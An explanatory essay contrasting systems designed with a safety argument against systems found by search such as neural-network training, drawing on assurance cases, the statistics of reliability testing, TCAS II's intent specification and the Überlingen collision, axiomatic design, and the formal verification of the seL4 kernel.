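# Design by argument structure versus design by search in safety-critical systems

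## Two ways to build a system, and what a safety argument is

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or do serious damage, such as the flight controls of an airliner, the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor or the software of a driverless car. Before such a system goes into service, somebody normally has to give reasons for believing that it is safe enough. How hard that is depends a good deal on how the system was built. Engineers put most of the older systems together piece by piece, knowing what each piece was for, and they gathered reasons for trusting the whole as they drew up the design. With a neural network, a computer instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well on some chosen measure. The engineers then have a network and a score, but no account of why the network works.

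Design by argument means building a system together with an argument for why it works, so that the system's parts match the steps of the argument. Design by search means scoring many candidate systems against an objective and keeping the best. Neural-network training and biological evolution are both design by search. The distinction comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020). *Search versus design* calls the first approach "design" and the second "search".

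### Construction and factorisation

Flint describes design as a loop between two activities, construction and factorisation. Construction is putting the available materials together and finding out what they do. Factorisation is rearranging the result into parts that each have a short description. For example, a programmer may start with a long tangle of code that happens to run, then separate out a chunk that takes a function and a starting point and returns the function's lowest point. The programmer can then forget how the chunk works and remember only that description.

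Flint calls such a label a helpful story, and it has to be simple and accurate. A story is simple if it is convenient for a human mind, which depends on what that mind already holds. People understand a set of linked database tables quite easily, although its full description is long, but struggle with the short definition of a ring in abstract algebra. A story is accurate if someone who treats the artefact as if it really were that simple is neither harmed nor surprised. An artefact together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. A comprehensible artefact is an abstraction layer made of parts that are themselves comprehensible artefacts, joined by only a limited amount of construction. A car meets this definition because the driver has a story about the pedals, the mechanic has one about the engine, and there are further stories about the engine's parts. A tree still does not meet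 it after centuries of botany.

The repetition at every level matters for neural networks because they lack it. A network that tells dogs from cats can be described clearly from the outside as taking a picture and returning a label, so a programmer can use it as a building block. But there is no comparable description one level down, so an inspector can't look there to find out why the labels are right.

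On this account, search is construction without factorisation. In network training, the computer works out which small changes to the numbers would improve the score, makes them, and repeats. Nothing in that loop favours parts that a person could describe. Flint adds a counting argument that most valid Python programs are spaghetti code, that most networks are presumably the same, and that a process which does not select for comprehensibility will therefore produce something unwieldy. This is suggestive more than conclusive, because training does not draw networks at random. Evolution does not select for comprehensibility either, yet it produced describable parts such as organs and cells. Flint grants the point about evolution and attributes it to the limited information a genome can hold.

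### Sorting a list

To show why the difference matters, Flint imagines needing a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest, where one wrong answer would kill someone. One could write the program or train a network to do the job.

Insertion sort is a textbook way to write a sorting program. The program keeps a sorted stretch at the front of the list. At each step, it moves the next number left past every larger number in that stretch. If the stretch was in order before the step, it is still in order afterwards, and one number longer. The stretch starts as a single number, which is already in order, so the whole list ends up in order, whatever its length. Each sentence of that argument corresponds to a line or two of code, so a reader who doubts a sentence knows which code to check.

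The problem also suits training about as well as any problem could. Correct answers are easy to generate, examples are unlimited, and everyone agrees on what the inputs can be. But even if the trained network passed every test, the tests would have a longest list and a largest number, and Flint would not vouch for the network beyond them. To trust it, Flint would take it apart layer by layer, write rough code for what each piece seemed to do, and check whether the pieces added up to a correct method, which amounts to recovering afterwards the argument that the written program came with.

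Later experiments support this worry. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on lists of up to 20 numbers. Accuracy on lists of 100 was below 1%, and neither more data nor a larger model changed that.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 different numbers until the networks made no errors. The networks differed only in the random values from which training started, yet they learned two different methods. When the researchers removed the second of the two attention layers (the components through which a transformer relates one item in a list to another), some networks still sorted perfectly and others got nothing right. Only the networks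 that relied on both layers could sort much longer lists. The others failed even on short lists when the numbers were consecutive, such as 40 to 55 in shuffled order. In the baseline setting, 26 of 100 starting points led to the method that used both layers.

Random tests on lists of 16 had almost no chance of including an unbroken run, which comes up about once in 10¹⁸ draws when 16 different numbers are drawn from 1 to 128, as in that baseline. Tests on longer lists would have separated the good networks from the bad. Gatmiry and colleagues also found that slightly larger starting values in the second layer made every network learn the better method. But when they changed the task to picking out the smallest number, the pattern reversed, and the networks relying on one layer handled long lists better. So the remedy does not carry over even between such similar tasks.

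The stakes in the example are artificial. A sensible engineer would avoid a system in which one badly sorted list kills somebody, or would at least check the output, which is easy for sorting.

### Where the two mix

Few people use either method in its pure form. Engineers try things, watch them fail and try again, and some let an optimiser choose the shape of a part. People who train neural networks choose the architecture, training data and objective, often for reasons they can state. Systems written by people can also be hard to understand, as old, undocumented code often is.

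Flint informally tested how much of design is really search. While writing a script for managing cloud-computing projects, Flint stopped every ten minutes for about five hours to note how the work was going. Most of it felt like following known recipes, and very little felt like going through alternatives. This is one person's introspection about a fairly easy job, and Flint suspects that an algorithmic puzzle might have gone differently. Still, one episode shows how trial and error in design differs from network training. A server kept returning an error code that normally means "access forbidden", and Flint spent some time on the login before finding that this server also returned the code for projects that did not exist yet. The failure led Flint to correct a mistaken explanation of the server's behaviour. Network training involves no such explanation, and a failed trial only adjusts the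 network's parameters.

The distinction is therefore one of degree, and it applies better to single properties than to whole systems. People may believe that a system has an important property because they can explain how the system produces it, or because the candidates without it scored worse. For example, a wing's exact curve may come from an optimiser, and its margin of strength from a calculation that an engineer can check.

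Flint, who hopes to automate design until it can compete with search, concludes that tests alone can establish trust only in simple artefacts. Flint cites the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves a new aircraft based on both flight tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. Safety engineers have a standard form for such descriptions.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

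The form is the assurance case, or safety case when the property at stake is safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, two specialists in dependable computing, describe it as a structure of claims, evidence and argument. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them, so that large claims rest on smaller ones and the smallest rest on evidence. For the doors of a lift, a very small case might run:

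- Claim: the lift cannot move while its doors are open.
- Argument: the motor gets current only through a switch that the closed doors press shut, and a spring brake grips whenever the current stops.
- Evidence: inspectors traced the wiring, the switch opened correctly in 100,000 trials, and the brake held a full car.

A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument. Here, the switch's contacts could weld together, letting current flow with the doors open. The engineers must then either add something, such as a second switch in series with its own evidence, or weaken their claim.

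In a full-sized case, Bloomfield and Rushby want reasons to believe that the requirements make the system safe where it will operate, that the specification (a precise statement of what the system must and must not do) covers those requirements, and that the finished system meets the specification. They also want reasons to believe that anything in the system beyond the requirements, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm.

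A formal proof is narrower and stricter. It is a proof in a logic, checked by a computer, that a model of the system meets its specification. It covers every case within the model, much as the informal argument for insertion sort does, but it does not cover anything outside the model. A proof about the lift's circuit could establish that no current reaches the motor while the switch is open, but not that real contacts never weld.

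Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this mismatch the deeper of two problems with proofs. The other was error by the person writing the proof or in the software producing it, which they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for it to hold (the checker, the specification, and the assumptions about hardware and environment). Because a proof depends on these, it usually serves as very strong evidence for some of the claims in an assurance case, not as a replacement for the case.

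### What testing alone can support

Engineers do this laborious work because testing the finished system for long enough to show that it is safe would be impractical. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one in the working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that working life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours.

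Suppose that a system has run for n hours of testing without a failure. If it fails at some constant but unknown rate λ per hour, its chance of getting through those n hours was e^(−λn). Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing else about the system, and they represent this ignorance by a flat prior: before the test, every value of λ has equal weight. Bayes' rule then reweights each value by how well it fits the clean test, so that the observer's belief about λ has the density n·e^(−λn). The chance of surviving t more hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

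∫ e^(−λt) · n·e^(−λn) dλ = n / (n + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

For t = n, this probability is 50%. For t = 10n, it is 1/11, or about 9%. The average value of λ after the test is 1/n, so supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 10⁹ hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate this as around 115,000 years, or well over a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, there is only a 50% chance that the next 10⁹ hours will pass without a failure. A 95% chance requires nineteen times as much testing, or more than two million years.

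Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior rather unrealistic, so they also ran the calculation backwards. They worked out what somebody would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their worked cases, the person had to give it a 46% chance before the test began, and the test raised that to 50%.

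Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In the records of one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults cause failures less often and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

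The tests must also be a random sample of real use, run on a rig that reproduces the real environment, with a reliable way of judging each result. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this very demanding even when the target is as modest as one failure in a thousand. Cheap computing has made huge numbers of simulated tests possible, but as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, doubts about the rig and the judging then limit what those tests can show.

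### What knowledge of the design adds

Airliners still fly safely because nobody relies on testing alone to assure them. Close examination of a design can give reason to think it contains no dangerous faults, and a system without faults does not fail, however long it runs. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults can therefore claim, before any testing, at least a 95% chance that it will run for any given period without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, calculated how much a test without failures then raises that probability.

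The difficulty lies in the other 5%, the chance that the system does have a fault, because someone must then estimate how often it will fail. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that even experts can do this, since experts judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore assume whatever makes the prediction worst, an approach known as conservative Bayesian inference. They prove that the worst case always puts the whole 5% on a single failure rate, which leaves only one unknown to vary.

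Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through the n-hour test. Its chance of getting through the test and then 10n further hours is x¹¹, because that is eleven stretches of n hours. A fault-free system gets through everything. Once the system has passed its test, then, the chance of 10n more hours without failure is

R(x) = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

At x = 0 any fault would have caused a failure during the test, and at x = 1 the fault never causes one, so R is 1 at both ends and lower in between. The derivative is zero where 209x¹⁰ + 10x¹¹ = 19, which gives x ≈ 0.784 and R ≈ 0.964. The worst fault therefore causes a failure about once in 4n hours. It has a 78% chance of causing no failure during the test, but then only a 9% chance of causing none over a period ten times as long. Even if any fault present is this one, the assessor's probability of 10n hours without failure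 is 96%, compared with 9% for the observer who knew nothing about the design.

The same calculation for other degrees of confidence gives these figures, which are worst cases except in the top row:

| Confidence in no faults, before the test | Chance of n more hours | Chance of 10n more hours | Limit for very long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge (flat prior) | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
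| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

The clean test run raised the figure by little more than one point, to 96%, and over longer periods it falls back towards 95%. Since testing helps most over short horizons, Bloomfield and Rushby favour a procedure they call bootstrapping. In the first year of service, when few copies are flying, confidence for perhaps 10⁵ hours is enough, and 10⁴ hours of testing on top of the prior confidence can supply it. The first year's clean record then supports the second year, when more copies are in use. They report that Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, rejects this procedure where it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it where justified confidence comes first. They also concede his point that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones.

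An assumption about the 5% chance of a fault can seem cautious but lead to an optimistic prediction. Suppose the assessor spreads that 5% evenly over every failure probability from 0 to 1, so that a faulty system would fail half the time on average. After 1,000 clean trials, nearly all of those possibilities are ruled out, and the predicted chance of any failure in the next 10,000 trials drops to about 1 in 21,000, compared with about 1 in 28 under the worst-case method. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against the even spread for this reason. They also accept that one real failure removes the confidence altogether, and think it should, because engineers who see a supposedly faultless system fail normally withdraw it and look for the fault.

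Researchers now apply these methods to the software of driverless cars, where incomplete operating records create another problem. Some records show that a safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to interpret them pessimistically.

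The argument now depends on the evidence for the 95%. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using a record of faultless earlier products from the same process, or checks that experience has shown to catch a high share of all faults. Such a record must be long. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts out knowing nothing about a method and sees it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 95% takes eighteen successes and no failures. The products in the record must also have been free of faults, which passing their tests doesn't establish. The sorting networks all passed the same test after the same training procedure, yet 74 out of 100 had learned the worse method.

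Checking a design requires someone to understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, so they would rather surround a trained component with simpler guards than vouch for the component itself. It is therefore unclear what could give anyone 95% confidence in a system found by search before testing starts.

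## TCAS II: collision avoidance written down with its reasons

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II, is an on-board computer that warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. It is a last resort when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. The United States has required it since December 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, extended the requirement worldwide from 2003.

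Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, estimate the risk for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the 1970 rate. Collisions are so rare that years can pass without one even with bad software, so the case for trusting TCAS II needs other support. People wrote its rules by hand, and much of their reasoning is public.

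### How the rules choose an advisory

TCAS II sends radio queries to nearby aircraft's transponders, which are the devices that report identity and altitude to ground radar. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply and reads the altitude from the reply itself. The system offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

From successive replies, the computer estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. The FAA, in a 2011 booklet on version 7.1 of the system, gives the formula as

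tau = 3600 × distance / closing speed,

with distance in nautical miles, speed in knots and the answer in seconds. At a closing speed of 600 knots, aircraft four miles apart are 24 seconds from meeting. At 60 knots they have four minutes.

TCAS II normally issues an alert only when both tau and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude are short. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the limit is 40 seconds for a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory, which tells them how to manoeuvre. Time limits alone give poor protection when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the aircraft would be only about 260 metres apart with 25 seconds left, and a small turn could bring them together. The designers therefore added fixed minimum distances, which in this altitude band are 0.55 nautical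 miles horizontally and 600 feet vertically.

The computer also extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass. If the other aircraft will pass far enough to one side, a filter suppresses the resolution advisory.

If a manoeuvre is necessary, the computer calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. Both calculations assume that the pilot reacts within five seconds, accelerates at 0.25 g and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. The computer normally chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, but it avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if staying on the same side gives enough separation, which is 350 feet in this band.

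The computer then looks for the weakest instruction that still gives the required separation. A pilot who is already climbing may only need to level off. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio, so when one selects a climb, the other may select only from the downward options. The computer keeps recalculating until the aircraft have passed, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

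These numbers depend on each other. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at 8,000 feet on a collision course, and only one of them manoeuvres. With 25 seconds left, its pilot takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the full rate of climb. By the time the aircraft meet, the climbing aircraft has risen about 460 feet, which is more than the required 350. If the pilot had taken ten seconds, it would have risen only about 335 feet. The 25-second limit is therefore justified in this case only if pilots respond promptly.

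### Intent specifications

A programmer who found the number 25 in the code could not tell from the code why it was there. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a form of documentation called an intent specification to keep such reasons within reach. She describes it in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, with TCAS II as the main example. An intent specification is a means-ends hierarchy, a description in levels, where each level says how the level above is achieved and why the level below exists. It has seven levels:

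| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0. Programme management | Project plans, progress and the safety plan |
| 1. System purpose | Goals, requirements, hazards, assumptions about the surroundings, known limitations |
| 2. Design principles | The ideas that make the system work, such as time to closest approach |
| 3. Architecture | What each component must do with every input, regardless of how anyone builds it |
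| 4. Design representation | Software and hardware designs |
| 5. Physical representation | Code and assembled hardware |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, training, audits and error reports |

*Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) explains that each level is a complete model of the system in its own terms, not just a more detailed version of the level above. Links connect each level to the levels on either side, and readers can follow them down to learn how something is done or up to learn why.

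One chain of links in the TCAS II specification begins at level 1 with the hazard that TCAS II might itself cause a near collision. From this hazard Leveson derives the constraint that the system must not create near misses, and from that a narrower constraint that it should avoid sending aircraft through each other's altitude where possible. The narrower constraint links to a level 2 design principle that TCAS II should delay any advisory that involves crossing if another aircraft seems about to cross the airliner's altitude but is still more than 600 feet above or below. This principle links to level 3 logic called Alt_Separation_Test, which states the condition precisely enough to program. The levels below contain the software design and the code, which manufacturers write for their own products.

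Someone who starts from the code and wonders about the 600 feet can follow the same links upwards. The design principle is accompanied by the assumption that most aircraft about to level off begin to do so while they are more than 600 feet away, so a short wait will often show that no crossing manoeuvre is necessary. If pilots began to level off later, an engineer would know which rule to reconsider. The requirement to handle closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots comes with the assumption that no airliner exceeds 600 knots. Without such notes, Leveson says, numbers become "gospel" and "everyone is afraid to change them".

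Writing reasons down also exposes weak ones. One TCAS II constraint requires advisory reversals to be "extremely rare", but Leveson could find no definition of the phrase in the documents available to her, and calls the requirement untestable. According to another entry, TCAS II receives too little information about its own aircraft's performance, so in some conditions it may command a climb that brings the aircraft close to a stall. The designers found no technical solution and left the problem to the flight manual. In an assurance case, this would be a defeater that the engineers could not remove, so they would have to weaken the claim.

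The intent specification came after the code. The FAA decided to develop TCAS in 1981, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype the following year, and version 6.0 entered regular service in June 1990. Leveson and her students wrote a formal model of the requirements to help with certification, using a language whose first version dates from 1990. She wrote levels 1 and 2 of the intent specification only later, as an experiment to show that such specifications were feasible, while her student Jon Reese rewrote the collision logic for level 3.

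Many of the reasons were older than this document. An engineer at the manufacturer Bendix had proposed using tau before TCAS existed, and Leveson says the designers considered the listed hazards. She also doesn't require engineers to complete the levels from top to bottom. Still, a record assembled afterwards is weaker evidence that the hazards shaped the design, because its author may supply a good reason for a choice the designers made for another reason or for none.

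### The design matrix

Links between purposes and parts help less if every purpose links to every part. Nam Suh, a mechanical engineer at MIT, built a theory of design around this problem. Suh (1996), in *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, separates functional requirements (FRs), which state what a product must achieve, from design parameters (DPs), the features that the designer chooses in order to achieve it. An equation connects the two lists:

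{FR} = [A]{DP}.

The design matrix [A] has a row for each requirement and a column for each parameter, and each entry gives that parameter's effect on that requirement. Under Suh's independence axiom, designers should keep the functional requirements independent by choosing parameters that let them satisfy each one without affecting the others.

The information axiom then ranks the designs that pass this test by how likely they are to succeed. Suh (1995), in *Designing-in of Quality Through Axiomatic Design*, measures the information content of an uncoupled design as the sum of −log₂ p over its requirements, where p is the probability of meeting each one. A requirement that is certain to be met adds nothing, and one with an even chance adds one bit. With only a hacksaw, cutting a metre-long rod to within 10 millimetres requires almost no information, but cutting it to within a thousandth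 of a millimetre requires an almost unlimited amount.

A bathroom tap shows what the matrix means for a safety argument. The two requirements are a certain flow and a certain temperature. Suppose that the hot supply is at 60°C, the cold supply is at 10°C and a tap with two handles lets through 4 litres per minute of each. The flow is then 8 litres per minute at 35°C. For small changes in the two flows, the design equation is roughly

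change in flow = 1 × (change in hot) + 1 × (change in cold)

change in temperature = 3.1 × (change in hot) − 3.1 × (change in cold).

All four entries in the matrix are non-zero, so Suh would call the design coupled. Opening the hot handle to 6 litres per minute increases the flow but also heats the water to 40°C. To get more water at the same temperature, the user has to adjust both handles.

On a single-lever tap, lifting the lever sets the total flow and swinging it sets the percentage of hot water:

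change in flow = 1 × (change in lift) + 0 × (change in swing)

change in temperature = 0 × (change in lift) + 0.5 × (change in swing).

This matrix is diagonal, meaning each requirement has a nonzero entry only for its own parameter. Suh calls the design uncoupled. The lever may still move two valves inside a single body, because the axiom concerns functions, not physical pieces. Suh gives the example of a drinks can, which meets twelve requirements with three pieces of metal.

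Suppose the water must never exceed 45°C. On the single-lever tap, a stop that limits the swing to 70% hot water is enough, since 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 45. This calculation doesn't involve the lift, so the limit holds at every flow, and an engineer can redesign the lift without checking the temperature again. On the two-handle tap, no stop on the hot handle alone can enforce the limit, because closing the cold handle leaves water at 60°C. The single-lever argument still depends on assumptions, and it would fail if the cold water lost pressure.

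A triangular matrix has zeros on only one side of the diagonal. A tap has this structure if one knob sets the temperature but also slightly changes the flow, and a second knob affects only the flow. An engineer can settle the temperature first, then reason about the flow with the mixing knob fixed. The reverse order would fail because changing the mix later would also change the flow. Suh calls such designs decoupled and accepts them if the designer sets the parameters in the right order.

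With a full matrix, no requirement can be argued for separately, because the engineer has to consider all the parameters together. This is easy for two valves but quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. A trained neural network seems to resemble this case, although this is an inference from Suh's definitions and not a result he reports. Training doesn't prevent one parameter from affecting many behaviours, so an engineer who changed some parameters to correct one behaviour would have to recheck all the other behaviours. Suh states that a design with fewer parameters than requirements is always coupled, but a network has far more parameters than requirements, so a shortage of parameters can't explain any coupling in it.

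Suh found the axioms by looking for what good designs had in common. He compares them to Newton's laws, which people accepted because nobody knew of exceptions. Jones, a NASA engineer, objects in *Axiomatic Design of Space Life Support Systems* (2017) that this means designers must take the method on faith. He points out that most designs are coupled to some extent, and that engineers and operators consider many mature, strongly coupled designs good. He also finds the information axiom difficult to apply, because the probability of success is hard to estimate and rather subjective. He prefers an ordinary comparison of cost, performance and reliability.

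These are fair objections to the axioms as laws of good design. A defender could reply that the coupled designs would have been even better uncoupled, but that is hard to test. The connection between the matrix and the safety argument holds either way, because it follows from the algebra. A parameter with a zero in a requirement's row cannot affect that requirement.

In *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist combine the two traditions by mapping the links between levels 1 and 2 of an intent specification in a matrix. They consider complete uncoupling usually impractical for a complex control system, so they aim for a triangular matrix. Their main concern is the cost of late changes, and one of their examples is TCAS II's ability to reverse an advisory. About four years after the original specification was written, experts realised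 that it did not adequately cover an intruding aircraft whose pilot ignores an advisory. Adding reversals required extensive design changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find.

### Heuristics and tuned numbers

TCAS II is itself coupled at an important point, because two of its requirements depend on the same time limits. It must warn early enough to prevent collisions, but it must also avoid needless alarms, which would lead pilots to distrust it. Raising the 25-second limit would give more protection but also more false alarms, so the designers could not justify a value from either requirement alone. The FAA says that development included millions of computer simulations to balance the two. The designers therefore relied partly on search to tune the rules they had written.

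The rules also became much more complicated than the four steps suggest. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the general procedure as fairly straightforward but the details as very complex. The specification contains many heuristics and parameter settings that compensate for sensor errors and for differences in how pilots respond. The FAA booklet mentions "numerous special conditions" throughout the logic but leaves them out as beyond its scope. In Flint's terms, the four steps are a helpful story, simple but only roughly accurate.

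The broad claim that TCAS II makes flying safer therefore rests largely on statistics. The FAA's safety studies estimated that the system would reduce near collisions by more than 90%, even though it would cause some new ones. The agency said this result holds only if the other aircraft reports its altitude accurately and does not manoeuvre in a way that defeats the advisory, and if the pilot responds in the way the logic was designed for.

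Early signs suggested that the last condition would often fail. Before version 7.0, some advisories required climbing pilots to descend or descending pilots to climb, and pilots did not follow most of these. Version 7.0 made such advisories less frequent. Later, some pilots responded to "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" by climbing or descending faster, although it always meant that they should do so more slowly. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level Off, Level Off".

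### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on courses that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS II. An air traffic controller in Zürich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS II told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS II, so both aircraft descended and collided.

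The Boeing's unit instructed its crew to descend faster 22 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's unit instructed its crew to climb faster eight seconds before it. Each instruction would have helped if the other crew had been following the instructions from their own unit. The aircraft collided near Überlingen at 34,890 feet, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both of the Boeing's pilots, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

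Kochenderfer and colleagues trace this failure to the deterministic model in TCAS II, which predicts a single future for each aircraft and does not allow for the range of pilot behaviour. They say the collision would not have happened if the logic had detected the Tupolev's descent and changed the Boeing's advisory to a climb. Version 7.0 allowed reversals between two equipped aircraft, but its conditions for a reversal did not deal properly with aircraft that were close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction. A near collision in Japan in 2001 had also involved a pilot who manoeuvred against an advisory.

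Version 7.1 added a rule for these vertical chases. According to the FAA, the standards for this version were approved in June 2008, almost six years after the accident. Kochenderfer and colleagues consider the rule a repair for one situation and argue that greater robustness requires a different type of logic. They pursued this in ACAS X, a successor that takes its advisories from a computer-optimised table.

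Rules and procedures were part of the problem, as well as software. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that German investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic company most widely. They also found that ICAO's rules on how pilots should respond to advisories were ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Leveson notes that TCAS II, air traffic control and the airline's procedures can all direct a pilot's response, so someone has to decide which takes priority. The designers of TCAS II intended the pilot to follow the advisory at once while the co-pilot informed the controller by radio. Their safety argument assumed that crews would do this, but that depended on regulators and airlines.

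## seL4: an operating-system kernel built to be proved correct

The TCAS II intent specification links reasons to code through notes, but a programmer can change the code without updating them. Computer scientists had proposed a stricter link long before. In 1969, Tony Hoare published a logic for proving statements about programs. A few years later, Edsger Dijkstra argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, because writing a program to suit a proof is much easier than finding a proof for a finished program.

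An operating system's kernel is a demanding test of this idea. It is the part that runs with full access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can corrupt every program on the machine. A team at UCLA tried to prove a kernel correct in the late 1970s and had finished about a fifth of its proofs after five person-years. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported proving the correctness of a microkernel, a kernel so small that even device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. They believed theirs was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

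### Hoare triples and loop invariants

The basic statement in Hoare's logic is a triple, {P} program {Q}. It means if the precondition P holds before the program runs, and the program finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} is true. Triples for short pieces of code combine into triples for longer ones if each piece's postcondition implies the next piece's precondition.

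Loops are harder because the number of steps varies. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. The argument for insertion sort relied on one, namely that the front stretch of the list is in order. Another simple case is a loop that adds up a list a of n numbers, with positions counted from 0:

    total := 0
    i := 0
    while i < n:
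        total := total + a[i]
        i := i + 1

The precondition is that a contains n numbers, and the postcondition is that total equals their sum. A suitable invariant is "total is the sum of the first i numbers, and i is at most n". The proof has three steps:

- Before the first pass, i and total are both 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0.
- If the invariant holds and i is less than n, adding a[i] makes total the sum of the first i + 1 numbers. The program then increases i by one, so the invariant holds again.
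- The loop stops only when i is no longer less than n. Since i is at most n, it must equal n, so total is the sum of the whole list.

The loop does stop, because n − i falls by one on every pass and cannot go below zero.

This proof has a gap on a real machine, because an unsigned 32-bit word can only hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to that maximum gives 0. If the list contains only 4,294,967,295 and 1, the second step fails and the program returns 0. The precondition must therefore also require that the sum fits in a word. Klein and colleagues used machine words instead of unlimited numbers even in their most abstract description of seL4, so that it would show such limits.

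### Refinement

A kernel's specification has to cover every request a program could make, and the proof has to connect that specification to thousands of lines of C. Klein and colleagues made that connection by refinement, which means showing that a simpler version of a system allows everything a more detailed version can do.

The scheduler, which chooses the thread (a running program or part of one) that gets the processor next, shows how the layers differ:

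| Layer | What the scheduler does | Size of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any runnable thread, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines of logic |
| Executable specification | Searches queues from the highest priority down for a runnable thread | 13,000 lines of logic, generated from 5,700 lines of the language Haskell |
| C code | Implements that search with pointers and arrays | 8,700 lines of C |

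To prove refinement, the team defined when a state of the detailed version matches a state of the simpler one. They then showed that whenever two states match and the detailed version takes a step, the simpler version can take a step that leads to a matching state. If the starting states match, the two versions stay matched however long they run, so matching is itself an invariant. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result also covers malicious ones.

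Engineers can now prove that the C code has a property by proving it of the abstract specification, as long as the property can be expressed as a Hoare triple. This is much easier because the specification is shorter.

Some properties, such as secrecy, do not carry over automatically. A scheduler that chose between threads according to the digits of a secret key would satisfy a specification that allows any choice, but other programs could learn about the key by watching which thread ran. Before proving that seL4 protects secrets, the team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and update the older proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) puts that work at 18.5 person-months.

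They also describe a separate automatic tool that proves that the compiled binary, which the processor runs, has the same meaning as the C code in the main proof. Where this tool applies, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base.

### Choices made for the proof

The team designed a new kernel rather than trying to prove an existing one correct. They wrote a prototype in Haskell. Developers could run it on simulated hardware, and a translator could turn it into definitions for Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Developers and proof engineers could therefore discuss changes before the design was settled. The first refinement proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. About half corrected errors, and the rest made the proof easier.

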